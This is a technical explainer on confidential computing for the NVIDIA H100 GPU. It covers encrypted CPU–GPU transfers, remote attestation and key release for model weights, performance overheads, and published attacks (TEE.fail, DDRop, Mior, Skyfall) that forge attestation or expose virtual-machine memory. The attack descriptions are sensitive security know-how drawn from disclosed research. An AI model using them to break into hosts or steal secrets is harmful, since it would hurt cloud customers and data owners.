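# Confidential computing on the NVIDIA H100: how the GPU protects data, proves its state, and could serve AI governance

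## How the H100 keeps data hidden from the server's operator

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The processing happens inside hardware that the machine's operator cannot inspect, and the hardware can prove to a remote party that its protections are on. Intel and AMD built the technique into server processors first. The NVIDIA H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that data centres use to train and run AI models, was the first commercial GPU to offer it. Customers who rent H100s from a cloud company use the feature to hide patient records or model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) from that company. Researchers in AI governance have proposed using the same feature to protect valuable models from thieves, or to let outsiders check how an owner uses a chip. How well it suits those purposes depends on which attackers it was designed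 to stop.

### Why a processor's protection stopped at the GPU

Encryption has long protected data in storage and data crossing a network. Data in use remained unprotected because a processor ordinarily needs unencrypted data in memory to compute on it. NVIDIA described this gap when it opened the H100's confidential computing feature to early users. On a rented server, that memory is accessible to the host, meaning the operator and its software. The most powerful such software is the hypervisor, which divides one physical server into virtual machines for different customers and can ordinarily read the memory of all of them.

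A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates part of a chip or machine from everything around it. Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The processor gives each CVM its own temporary key and uses it to encrypt the CVM's data before sending it to the memory chips. A hypervisor that tries to read this data gets ciphertext or an error.

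That protection covered the processor and the CVM's private memory, but not plugged-in devices. This does little harm with a disk or a network card, which only stores or passes along data that the CVM can encrypt first. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a reconstruction of NVIDIA's largely undocumented system by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, explains that a GPU must hold code and data in plaintext in its own memory to compute with them. In normal mode, the host's administrators can read and change that memory over PCIe, the bus that connects the processor and GPU. A customer who protected a model inside a CVM could therefore still expose all of it to them by running it on the GPU.

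Academic designs for protecting data on GPUs came before the H100. Graviton, from 2018, changed the unit that receives the GPU's commands, and HIX, from 2019, changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Neither was ready to deploy. Gu and colleagues note that Graviton could only be emulated, because NVIDIA's hardware is closed, and that HIX left the PCIe link and the GPU's memory open to physical attack.

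NVIDIA's approach began with a GPU feature for protecting Hollywood films, the "video protected region". This area of memory held decoded film frames that only the display hardware could send out of the chip. Engineers adapted the idea to the Ampere generation, the one before the H100's Hopper, and Microsoft tried it with selected customers on its Azure cloud. This partial version hid data but not code, and did not prevent tampering with either. The H100 got the full set of protections late in its hardware development. NVIDIA opened early access in July 2023, and the release notes for the finished version are dated February 2024 (NVIDIA, 2024). NVIDIA announced that version on its blog in April, for one GPU per virtual machine. Azure began selling such machines to all customers in September 2024, as Hande (2024) announced in *General Availability*.

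### The attacker in the design

NVIDIA's design assumes the host is hostile. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may control the server's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and may watch or alter the traffic between processor and GPU. The attacker may also load different firmware onto the GPU, move it from one CVM to another, or remove it from the machine. NVIDIA's first white paper on the feature, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), adds "basic physical attacks". The standard example is an interposer, a device that sits between a connector and its socket and records all the traffic between them.

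The design is not meant to stop denial of service, since whoever runs a server can always cut its power. It is also not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring inside. Gu and colleagues describe such probing as technically hard and likely to destroy the silicon.

These assumptions describe a cloud company, or an employee or intruder with the company's access, who wants a customer's data but does not want to wreck expensive hardware to get it. The customer's CVM is treated as trusted and has full privileges over the GPU. The host decides whether to turn on CC mode, the setting that activates the protections. In the cloud this is harmless, because the customer can check the mode, along with the GPU's identity and firmware, before sending anything secret, and can decline to use the GPU. But an owner with no such customer can leave the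 mode off, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the protections to bind the chip's owner.

### From the CVM to the GPU and back

To turn CC mode on, the host sets a bit in a small permanent memory on the GPU board and resets the GPU. During the reset, firmware locks the GPU's memory, wipes it and raises the firewalls before anyone can use the card. The NVIDIA driver inside the CVM then opens a secure session with the GPU. The driver and GPU use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard way to agree on a secret number without sending it across the link.

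They derive all the working keys from that master secret. On the H100, Gu and colleagues counted six keys for the processor that manages the GPU, six for a dedicated security processor, and 32 for the copy engines, which move bulk data in and out. Each of the eight copy engines has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system. Model weights or a user's prompt then travel as follows.

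1. Software in the CVM encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, using a 256-bit key. The result is ciphertext plus an authentication tag, a short code that only a holder of the key can compute.
2. The CVM writes both into a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory with no protection of its own. The GPU can reach this memory, and so can the host, which finds only ciphertext there.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe and recomputes the tag. If the tags match, it decrypts the data into the protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot read.
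4. The GPU's cores compute on the plaintext. Once they are working in the protected region, any attempt to reach memory outside it triggers a fault.
5. A copy engine encrypts the result under the key for the return direction and places it in the bounce buffer, where the CVM collects, checks and decrypts it.

Programs for the GPU and the commands that launch them must also be encrypted, or at least signed so that tampering can be detected, when they cross to the GPU. Because CUDA, the NVIDIA software layer that moves users' data, is closed-source, Gu and colleagues inferred the data's probable route from the keys CUDA requests. They also found that some metadata crosses unencrypted.

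An attacker could record a valid encrypted message and send it again later. To prevent this, the design uses a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (IV), which increases with every message. AES-GCM takes the IV as input along with the key and the plaintext. According to Nertney, the receiver ignores any IV sent with a message and uses its own count. If message 7 arrives again when the receiver has reached 12, the receiver computes the tag with 12, the tags differ, and decryption fails. The changing IV also keeps identical plaintexts from producing the same ciphertext.

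An IV must not be reused with the same key, because reuse severely weakens the cipher. The session therefore needs a new key before its IVs run out. NVIDIA's software can change the key automatically on a single H100, but according to the August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), key rotation was missing for the newer Blackwell GPUs and for the eight-GPU mode described below. In that mode, running out of IVs crashes the application, and the remedy is to restart the CVM.

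The firewalls block the routes around this path. One on PCIe stops the host from reading the protected region, and one on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, stops neighbouring GPUs from reading it. A third mechanism hides most of the control registers, the small memory cells through which software controls the chip. Gu and colleagues measured its effect by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time, with CC mode off and on. The share of reads that returned non-zero values was 7.94% with it off and 0.02% with it on. CC mode also limits the debugging and remote-management interfaces to basic health readings and switches off the performance counters, from which an observer could infer what a program is doing. A separate developer mode leaves the counters on, and the GPU's signed report of its state shows when that mode is active.

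When the CVM shuts down, its keys are lost, and the GPU must go through another reset and wipe before it accepts a new session. The keys are also lost if the driver unloads because the GPU is idle, so users have to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

### Plaintext in the GPU's memory

The H100 does not encrypt data inside the protected region. Its main memory consists of stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the GPU chip, and firewalls protect the unencrypted data stored there. NVIDIA argues that an interposer placed to intercept this data would need a connector or exposed wires, and memory inside the package has neither. Leaving the data unencrypted also lets the cores read it at full memory bandwidth, which matters because language models spend much of their time fetching weights.

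*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) counts the H100's unencrypted memory as a weakness compared with Intel's processors, which encrypt theirs. Those processors need encryption more, because their memory sits on removable modules that anyone with basic tools can reach. NVIDIA's reasoning holds up against a technician in a data centre. But it rests on the cost of an attack, which might not deter a well-equipped laboratory that owns the chip and can afford to ruin a few.

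### Eight GPUs at once, and the Blackwell generation

Large models need more than one GPU. Nertney's 2023 white paper described GPUs exchanging encrypted data over NVLink through their own bounce buffers, at some loss of speed. NVIDIA later released a mode called Protected PCIe, which instead leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. It assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them to a single CVM, and encrypts the data that crosses PCIe. Someone who can tap the connections between the GPUs could therefore read the data passing over them, including intermediate results of the computation when a model is spread across all eight. Customers who want every link encrypted must use one H100 per CVM, and data moves slowly between such machines. Chrapek and colleagues cite a rate of about 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s without the protections.

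Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, removes the trade-off by encrypting NVLink in hardware. The encrypted links run at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited confidential use of the B200, a Blackwell chip for data centres, to one GPU per CVM. A later NVIDIA post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, lists encrypted NVLink across up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and its successor, the B300.

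It is less clear whether the B200 encrypts its HBM. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, another Blackwell chip, does. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes describe the B200 but mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package. That fits NVIDIA's earlier argument about packaging, and it is safer to treat encrypted HBM on the B200 as unconfirmed.

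Blackwell should eventually also remove the need for the bounce buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two industry standards, TDISP and IDE, under which the processor admits the GPU into the trusted environment and the PCIe hardware encrypts the link itself. The GPU can then read the CVM's private memory directly. The processor, GPU and operating system must all support the standards. Gu and colleagues report that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on bounce buffers as of NVIDIA's driver version 590.

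### What the protection costs

Most existing programs run unchanged in CC mode, though NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list dozens of CUDA functions that do not work. Most of these either share memory or signals with resources outside the trusted environment or copy data between the CVM and a special array format on the GPU. The main drawback of CC mode is slower data transfer between the CVM and the GPU. NVIDIA's 2023 documents give a rate of about 4 GB/s, limited by how fast the processor can encrypt. At that rate, loading a model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each (60 GB) takes 15 seconds, and transferring a page of chat (around 4 kilobytes) takes a millionth of a second.

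Volume is only half of it, because each separate job that the CVM sends to the GPU also carries a small fixed delay for encrypting and checking its commands. Roughly:

extra time ≈ D/B + n × t

Here D is the amount of data moved, B the encrypted transfer rate, n the number of jobs and t the added delay per job. The first term slightly overstates the overhead, since an unencrypted transfer also takes time. When a model is already loaded and processing queries, D is tiny, so the second term usually dominates, as NVIDIA says of its own tests. The overhead shrinks when each job gives the GPU more work.

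Measured slowdowns vary more than NVIDIA's marketing suggests. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) compared the two modes on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters, slowed from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (word fragments) per second, a loss of 15.0%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion, slowed from 994 to 820, a loss of 17.5%. The paper reports larger losses, 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the gap by the slower speed.

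The same study found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token in CC mode, but most of the measured wait was probably time in a queue. The test sent Mistral ten requests a second, while the server completed only about 1.5 a second in the study's other experiment, and waits ran to several minutes in both modes. The other experiment is more useful for planning because it held the number of simultaneous requests steady. With 100 requests in progress, CC mode reduced Mistral's rate from 1.54 to 1.32 requests per second. Qwen stopped gaining speed at about 32 simultaneous requests in CC mode and at about 40 without it.

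Earlier studies found smaller losses. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B on an H100 in Azure and lost between 4.4% and 7.5% of throughput. The loss shrank as they processed more requests together or gave the model longer inputs. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues served one request at a time and measured a loss of 6.85% for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.58% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 and nothing detectable for Llama-3.1-70B. The 70B result is weak evidence of a low overhead, because they had compressed the model to fit on one GPU and it produced only 2.5 tokens per second, so slowly that almost any fixed delay would be too small to detect.

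Zhu and colleagues concluded that bigger models lose less performance, but in the test by Wang and colleagues the bigger model lost more. The formula above suggests that the loss depends on the amount of computation per job rather than the model's total size, which could explain the difference. The bigger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about three billion parameters per token, so it gives the GPU less arithmetic per token than Mistral does. This explanation is a guess, because Wang and colleagues did not profile where the time went. The studies also don't show why Wang and colleagues measured losses two to three times those of Chrapek and colleagues on a model of similar size; the processor, the serving software and the load all differed.

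NVIDIA's figures for Blackwell come from a much larger mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-397B, on B300 hardware with software tuned for CC mode. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance in the headline of its post, but only two of the fourteen settings in the post reached that level. The loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%.

All of these tests kept one model in the GPU's memory. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) instead tested a single H100 that switched among three models of seven or eight billion parameters as requests came in. The model files ranged from 16 to 27 GB, so each switch would take four to seven seconds at 4 GB/s. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without CC mode, which means that turning it on reduced throughput by roughly a third. With CC mode on, the server met a 40-second deadline for half the requests, compared with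 70% with it off.

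## What an attestation report proves

A cloud customer who wants the H100's protections needs to confirm remotely that the host has switched them on. In remote attestation, a computer produces signed evidence about its own state so that a party elsewhere can decide whether to trust it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a framework from the internet standards body IETF, divides the work among three roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier judges it against a policy, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result.

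Attestation lets a distant customer find out which firmware version a chip is running, which neither encryption nor secure boot does. Encryption hides data, but a customer can still send encrypted data to an impostor. Secure boot prevents a chip from running firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, but it gives a distant customer no information, and an old version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature.

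Suppose a developer runs a valuable model on a rented server with an Intel processor and an H100. The developer uploads the weights in encrypted form, so the host can copy them but not read them. The decryption key stays with a key broker, a program on a machine the developer controls. The broker sends the key to the CVM only if both the processor and the GPU pass attestation. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA, proposes this arrangement for training confidential models. In that design, the application exits if the broker withholds the key.

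### From the fused key to the "ready" state

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for that key. According to Gu and colleagues, only the GPU's dedicated security processor can read this key. A host that imitates an H100 in software has no such key, so it cannot sign a report that the broker will accept.

When the GPU starts, each stage checks the signature on the next stage's firmware before running it. The Foundation Security Processor, a small controller on the GPU, starts first. Code in its permanent memory checks its firmware, and on some boards a separate Microchip security controller checks it too. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the first part of the firmware for the processor that manages the GPU, and that part checks the rest. The dedicated security processor starts last. The NVIDIA driver supplies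 the management firmware through memory that the host can alter, but altered firmware fails the signature check and does not run.

During this process the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware, so the key changes if that firmware changes. The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key, and it uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

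A chain of five certificates connects the report to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the three above them, which are NVIDIA's provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise present a false chain ending in a false root.

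A genuine chip can also become untrustworthy, for instance if someone extracts its key. The verifier therefore checks with NVIDIA's online status service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. The query includes a random number that the signed answer must repeat, so the host can't replay a "good" answer from before a revocation. Revocation is important because the certificates may never expire in practice. Intel (2026) published a sample result for Blackwell GPUs in which the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999.

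If the chain passes, the verifier requests the report. The request contains a nonce, a random number used once, which the GPU includes in the data it signs. Without the nonce, the host could record a good report while CC mode was on, restart the GPU with the mode off, and send the recorded report to the broker. The old report would still have a valid signature, but it would contain the wrong nonce.

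The report holds 64 measurement records, each with a hash, its size and a description of its format, along with plain information such as the driver and firmware versions. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, list what the records cover:

- settings fixed at manufacture, such as whether anyone can debug the chip
- firmware stored on the GPU board, and firmware that the driver loads
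- protections set up during boot, such as the PCIe firewall
- settings that can change while the GPU is running

The report also includes the CC mode, so the broker can refuse a GPU that the host has misconfigured. The records cover only selected parts of the chip's state because hashing every register and all of the memory would be impractical.

A hash is useful only if the verifier knows what value to expect. NVIDIA generates, signs and publishes reference values for each new version of the driver or the board's firmware. The verifier uses the version information in the report to fetch the right files, checks their signatures and compares the report's records with the allowed values. This comparison detects a GPU that runs modified firmware or has a firewall switched off.

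A mismatch can occur without an attack. NVIDIA has warned that some healthy Hopper GPUs fail attestation with older drivers because a repair feature permanently disabled a faulty memory channel, which changed the chip's measurements. If everything matches, software in the CVM can switch the GPU to "ready", and only then will the GPU run CUDA programs.

### Local and remote verifiers

NVIDIA offers two main ways to run these checks. One is the local verifier, a program that runs inside the CVM. Because its result comes from software on the rented server, the developer has to know that the CVM contains the real verifier and not one that passes every GPU. The developer can confirm this from the processor's report if the report's measurements cover the verifier. Users also have to keep the verifier up to date. NVIDIA ended support for the older Python version in September 2026, so anyone still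 running it gets no security fixes.

The alternative is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which receives the GPU's report over the internet and returns a signed token with the result. The broker can check NVIDIA's signature on the token without relying on any verifier inside the CVM. The developer must instead trust NVIDIA to run the checks honestly, although NVIDIA runs the service in an attested enclave of its own. NVIDIA also collects the user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity. The service must also be available, and Intel warns that the nonce can expire during a long delay at NRAS, causing the attestation to fail.

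NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the remote service highest for security and suggests the local verifier for testing and isolated networks. The local verifier makes a user only slightly more independent of NVIDIA, because it still gets its reference values and revocation data from the company. A third product, Trust Outpost, keeps copies of that data on the customer's premises, but according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, customers need an agreement with the company to use it. The stored copies also lack any revocations that NVIDIA has issued since the last update.

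### Releasing the key

The broker sends the weight key to the CVM, so it needs evidence about the CVM as well as the GPU. The Intel processor provides this evidence in a report containing a measurement of the CVM's initial contents, further measurements from the boot process, and 64 bytes that software in the CVM can set freely. In the example, the CVM generates a temporary public-private key pair and fills the 64 bytes with a value computed from the public key and the broker's nonce. The exchange then runs as follows.

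1. The broker checks the signature on the processor's report and follows its certificates to Intel. This rules out an ordinary, unprotected virtual machine.
2. It compares the measurements with those of the software image that the developer built. If the host has added a program that copies out the weights, the measurements differ.
3. It checks the 64 bytes against the nonce it sent and the public key it received. This rules out an old processor report, and it stops the host from substituting a public key of its own.
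4. It checks the GPU's result, including the nonce, the CC mode and the debug status.
5. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the weight key with the CVM's public key and sends it. The host can intercept the message but cannot open it.

The CVM can then decrypt the weights and pass them to the GPU over their encrypted session.

Two valid reports do not by themselves show that the processor and the GPU belong to the same machine. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common format for combined results, with a field that records whether all the components are provably bound to each other (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). The field can be "true", "false" or "unknown". Under the draft, a broker is expected to release secrets only if every component is both bound and trusted, and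 the result is valid only for the moment when the machine collected the evidence. If someone adds a GPU afterwards, the system must block it or attest everything again.

A broker should check the details of a result as well as its overall status. In the draft's sample result, the overall status is "affirming", the passing grade, but the details mark the Intel platform as out of date and list two security advisories. The values are illustrative, but a broker that read only the overall status would send the key to such a machine.

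### What a valid GPU report leaves out

A GPU report does not identify the AI model or program running on the GPU. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists about thirty results for each GPU, such as the hardware model, the firmware version and whether the measurements matched, but none concerns the workload. In the example, the developer learns what is running from the CVM's measurements. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of a reference design for serving proprietary models, requires the hash of the CVM's software image to be on record before a broker releases a production key. The design also disables remote login and administrator access inside the CVM, because otherwise someone could log in to an approved image after attestation and take the weights.

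The GPU report does not cover the NVIDIA driver in the CVM, even though one set of reference values is named "driver". In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified driver module. According to a reply, these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. This omission is serious if the developer relies on the GPU report alone, because the driver negotiates the session keys and a malicious one could leak them. The CVM's measurements therefore have to cover the driver too.

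The report also does not contain the chip's location. NRAS receives the request from an IP address, but that address shows only where the request entered the internet, and a machine other than the GPU's host may have forwarded it.

Finally, matching measurements show that the firmware is a version NVIDIA approved, but not that it is free of bugs. If researchers later find a flaw in that version, GPUs that already passed attestation were vulnerable when they passed, and new reports will keep passing until NVIDIA changes its reference values or revokes a certificate.

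### Dependence on NVIDIA

NVIDIA issues the chips' identities, signs their firmware, publishes the reference values and decides what to revoke. A dishonest NVIDIA, or someone who had stolen its signing keys, could certify a fake GPU. A dishonest NVIDIA could also sign firmware that leaks data and publish matching reference values. The broker in the example would then see every GPU check pass and release the weight key.

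A user who distrusts NVIDIA gains little by running a separate verifier, which would still compare NVIDIA's firmware with NVIDIA's own list. Most of that firmware is closed source, so outsiders cannot rebuild it to see what a given hash represents. The user could approve particular firmware versions and reject later ones, which would limit the harm from a bad update but not from a flaw in the approved versions.

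NVIDIA can also exclude a chip. If it revoked a working GPU's certificate, brokers that follow the normal policy would stop sending keys to that GPU. Relying on NVIDIA in this way is reasonable for a customer worried about the cloud company, because NVIDIA does not run the server and the customer already depends on its hardware. It is harder to accept for a government that wants to use attestation to check how others use their chips.

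### A test on Google Cloud

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tried to attest both processors in practice, using early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100s. Intel already had a service meant to check both reports together, but compatibility problems kept it from working on Google Cloud, so CENSUS connected the two procedures by hand.

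Its client sent a nonce to a small server program in the CVM. The program created a certificate for encrypted connections and put the nonce and the certificate's hash into the processor's report. After checking that report, the client connected again, confirmed that the server presented the same certificate, and requested the GPU's attestation over that connection. It then uploaded its workload to the server. The server generated the GPU's nonce itself, so the client relied on the software covered by the processor's report to ensure that the GPU report was fresh.

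The basic procedures worked, but CENSUS found several gaps:

- **CVM firmware:** Google provides a way to verify the firmware that starts the CVM, but not its source code. Outsiders also had no way to rebuild Intel's TDX module and confirm its hash. The company did manage to rebuild the Intel program that signs the processor's reports, and the result matched.
- **Intel's signing power:** Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. It could therefore re-sign a report after someone had tampered with it, though CENSUS considered this unlikely.
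- **Ready state:** The GPU's report does not record whether the GPU is "ready". The practical risk seems small, because the GPU refuses to run workloads until software in the CVM has set that state.
- **Sharing a GPU:** The testers could not turn on the feature that divides one H100 among several customers, and did not establish why.

CENSUS also reported a bug in Intel's verification service and advised customers to compare the service's token with the original processor report. A customer who skips this comparison is trusting the service even though the hardware's signature is available.

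By June 2026, Intel was offering combined attestation for the H100 and B200, including on some cloud providers' machines. Intel's service checks the processor's report and, by default, forwards the GPU's report to NRAS, so a developer who uses it depends on both Intel and NVIDIA.

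## Where the protection fails

The developer in the key-release example needs the CVM and the GPU to hide the weights, the attestation reports to describe the machine accurately, and the key to reach only that machine. Researchers have found problems with all three guarantees, and the most serious problems are outside the GPU.

### Leaks in the traffic between the CVM and the GPU

Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, worked around the closed firmware and CUDA software in several ways. They added logging to the NVIDIA drivers whose source code is public. They also replaced a cryptographic library that CUDA uses with a version that recorded each call, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Finally, they inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would.

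Gu and colleagues scanned the GPU's registers in CC mode and found 1,042 fields that still returned values, while 99.78% read zero. Some registers have to stay readable so that the operator can manage the card. NVIDIA does not publish what most of them do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 1,042 fields reveal sensitive information. A zero can mean either a hidden register or an address with no register behind it. Gu and colleagues called on NVIDIA to explain what the exposed fields are for.

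They also traced six paths by which data crosses between the CVM and the GPU:

| Data path | What the host can see or change | What stays protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver's commands to the GPU's management processor | Message headers and queue positions | Contents of commands and replies |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer | The data itself |
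| Reports of memory faults | A counter that moves when a fault occurs | Details of the fault |
| Unified memory (one address space for processor and GPU) | The queue and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others | Signed setup commands; later commands and signals |
| Memory wiping | Wipe commands (readable) and completion signals (changeable) | Wipe commands, against tampering |
| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown |

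The first path has the clearest weakness. The host cannot read or alter a command's contents, but it can sometimes infer a command's type from its header. By changing the queue positions, the host might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

Transfer times give the host less precise information. The researchers recorded 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host could use this difference to tell large transfers from small ones, but not to learn what they contained.

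The completion signals are unprotected because the GPU's dedicated security processor can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. The host can therefore change the processor's "finished" messages before they reach the driver. A false message might lead the driver to treat memory as wiped before it has been, though Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate such an attack.

None of these experiments exposed model weights, prompts or other user data. But they could not rule out such exposure, because user data travels along the CUDA path, where the researchers could not check how the software used its encryption keys. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the headers and evening out the transfer times. Their paper includes no response from NVIDIA.

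Researchers have also flipped bits in the memory of NVIDIA workstation GPUs by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells (a "Rowhammer" attack), but no such attack is publicly known to work on the H100.

### TEE.fail and borrowed GPU reports

Because the CVM holds both the weights and the GPU session keys, an attacker who breaks into it does not need to attack the GPU. Intel and AMD processors protect the CVM by encrypting its memory, but writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Both companies accepted this weakness in order to encrypt the very large memories of servers. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can learn which values repeat and, in some programs, work out a secret from the pattern.

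In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that exploits this repetition. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the attacker must control the server's operating system and have physical access to place an interposer between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools.

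Researchers extracted an Intel key from a server that Intel's attestation system rated fully up to date. This key certifies the keys that sign the processor's attestation reports. Anyone who holds it can therefore sign a report with any measurements, even for a virtual machine with no protection.

The stolen Intel key also defeats GPU attestation, because valid processor and GPU reports do not have to come from the same machine. Intel's documentation for its combined attestation service allows the GPU to be on a remote server. In the key-release example, an attacker could present a forged processor report alongside a genuine report from an H100 in someone else's computer. Both reports would pass, and the broker would encrypt the weight key for the attacker.

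Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, a tool from the company Phala Network for running applications under Intel TDX. They tested two dstack applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without any TEE protection. The GPU report they presented was real, but it described a GPU that was not doing the work. They did not extract a key from an H100 or break its encryption.

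AMD's processors were vulnerable too. On the newest generation, Zen 5, the researchers extracted signing keys from a cryptographic program running inside a CVM. AMD's "ciphertext hiding" feature did not prevent this, because it stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but not a device attached to the memory itself.

Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. In its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it planned no mitigations. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel left unchanged its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that a microcode update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory.

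The researchers answer that many people use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let any machine join from anywhere if it presents a valid attestation report. The operator of such a machine has the physical access that TEE.fail requires.

Intel and AMD designed these products for data centres where the operator provides physical security, so their exclusion of physical attacks is consistent. The exclusion also limits what the H100 can offer, because the H100 cannot run confidentially without a CVM. NVIDIA designed the PCIe traffic to withstand an interposer, but an interposer on the processor's memory bypasses that protection.

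### DDRop

DDRop, an attack made public in September 2026, interferes with memory traffic, whereas TEE.fail only observes it. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that makes a memory module discard selected writes, leaving old data in place. The processor accepts the old data because it still decrypts correctly and the encryption has no "freshness" check to confirm that a value is the latest one written.

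The parts cost $159 per device when ten are built. An attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and must also control the server's hypervisor and BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The rest of the attack runs in software. The researchers suggest that a rogue technician could install the device or someone could plant it while the server was in transit.

One of the attack's two main results on Intel TDX was switching another customer's CVM into debug mode, which let the hypervisor copy the CVM's memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Afterwards, the attacker could restore the original data and leave the attestation status unchanged. This worked in TDX's default mode, but a stricter optional mode prevents it.

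The second attack worked in both modes. The researchers launched their own CVM and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate CVM. When their CVM requested a report, Intel's firmware signed the false measurement.

For a key broker, this could be harder to handle than a stolen key. The attacker could attach a real H100 in CC mode to a CVM containing a program that copies out the weights. The processor's signature would be valid, and the GPU would really be in the same machine. The draft format by Kostal and colleagues is meant to record proof that the two belong together, but that proof would not reveal the problem.

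DDRop also affects AMD SEV-SNP, although De Meulemeester and colleagues describe forged attestation only for Intel. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and that earlier attacks had only read data. The researchers told Intel and AMD about the attack before publication. Both companies had already said in response to TEE.fail that interposers were out of scope.

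### Attacks that need only software

Mior achieves similar results on AMD processors without anyone touching the memory modules. The attack corrupts the start-up of SEV-SNP, according to *Mior* (2026), the project page of the ETH Zurich researchers who found it. During start-up, AMD's security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers diverted some of these writes to a device they controlled, which left part of the real table blank. The hypervisor could then change the protections the table was supposed to enforce.

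Mior requires an attacker to control the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device on the PCIe bus, such as a graphics card. AMD's threat model assumes that the hypervisor and BIOS may be hostile, so the company could not dismiss Mior as out of scope.

*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, in The Hacker News (2026), reports that researchers read and changed a CVM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they gave a malicious CVM the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation reports described the wrong software. They ran the attack on a single Zen 5 processor. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not change the BIOS on those machines. Gu and colleagues ran their H100 experiments on a server with Zen 4 processors.

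AMD lists security firmware against Mior dated 12 August 2026, and planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December.

The Hacker News reported both attacks in November 2026. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google developed the second, Skyfall, which requires only control of the hypervisor. It recovers data that the processor leaves in its cache when a CVM fails to start. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test CVM, but they had modified its kernel to pause while the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could use a known technique to reach the same moment. AMD lists a microcode fix for Skyfall, also dated 12 August, and planned to release the platform firmware in November.

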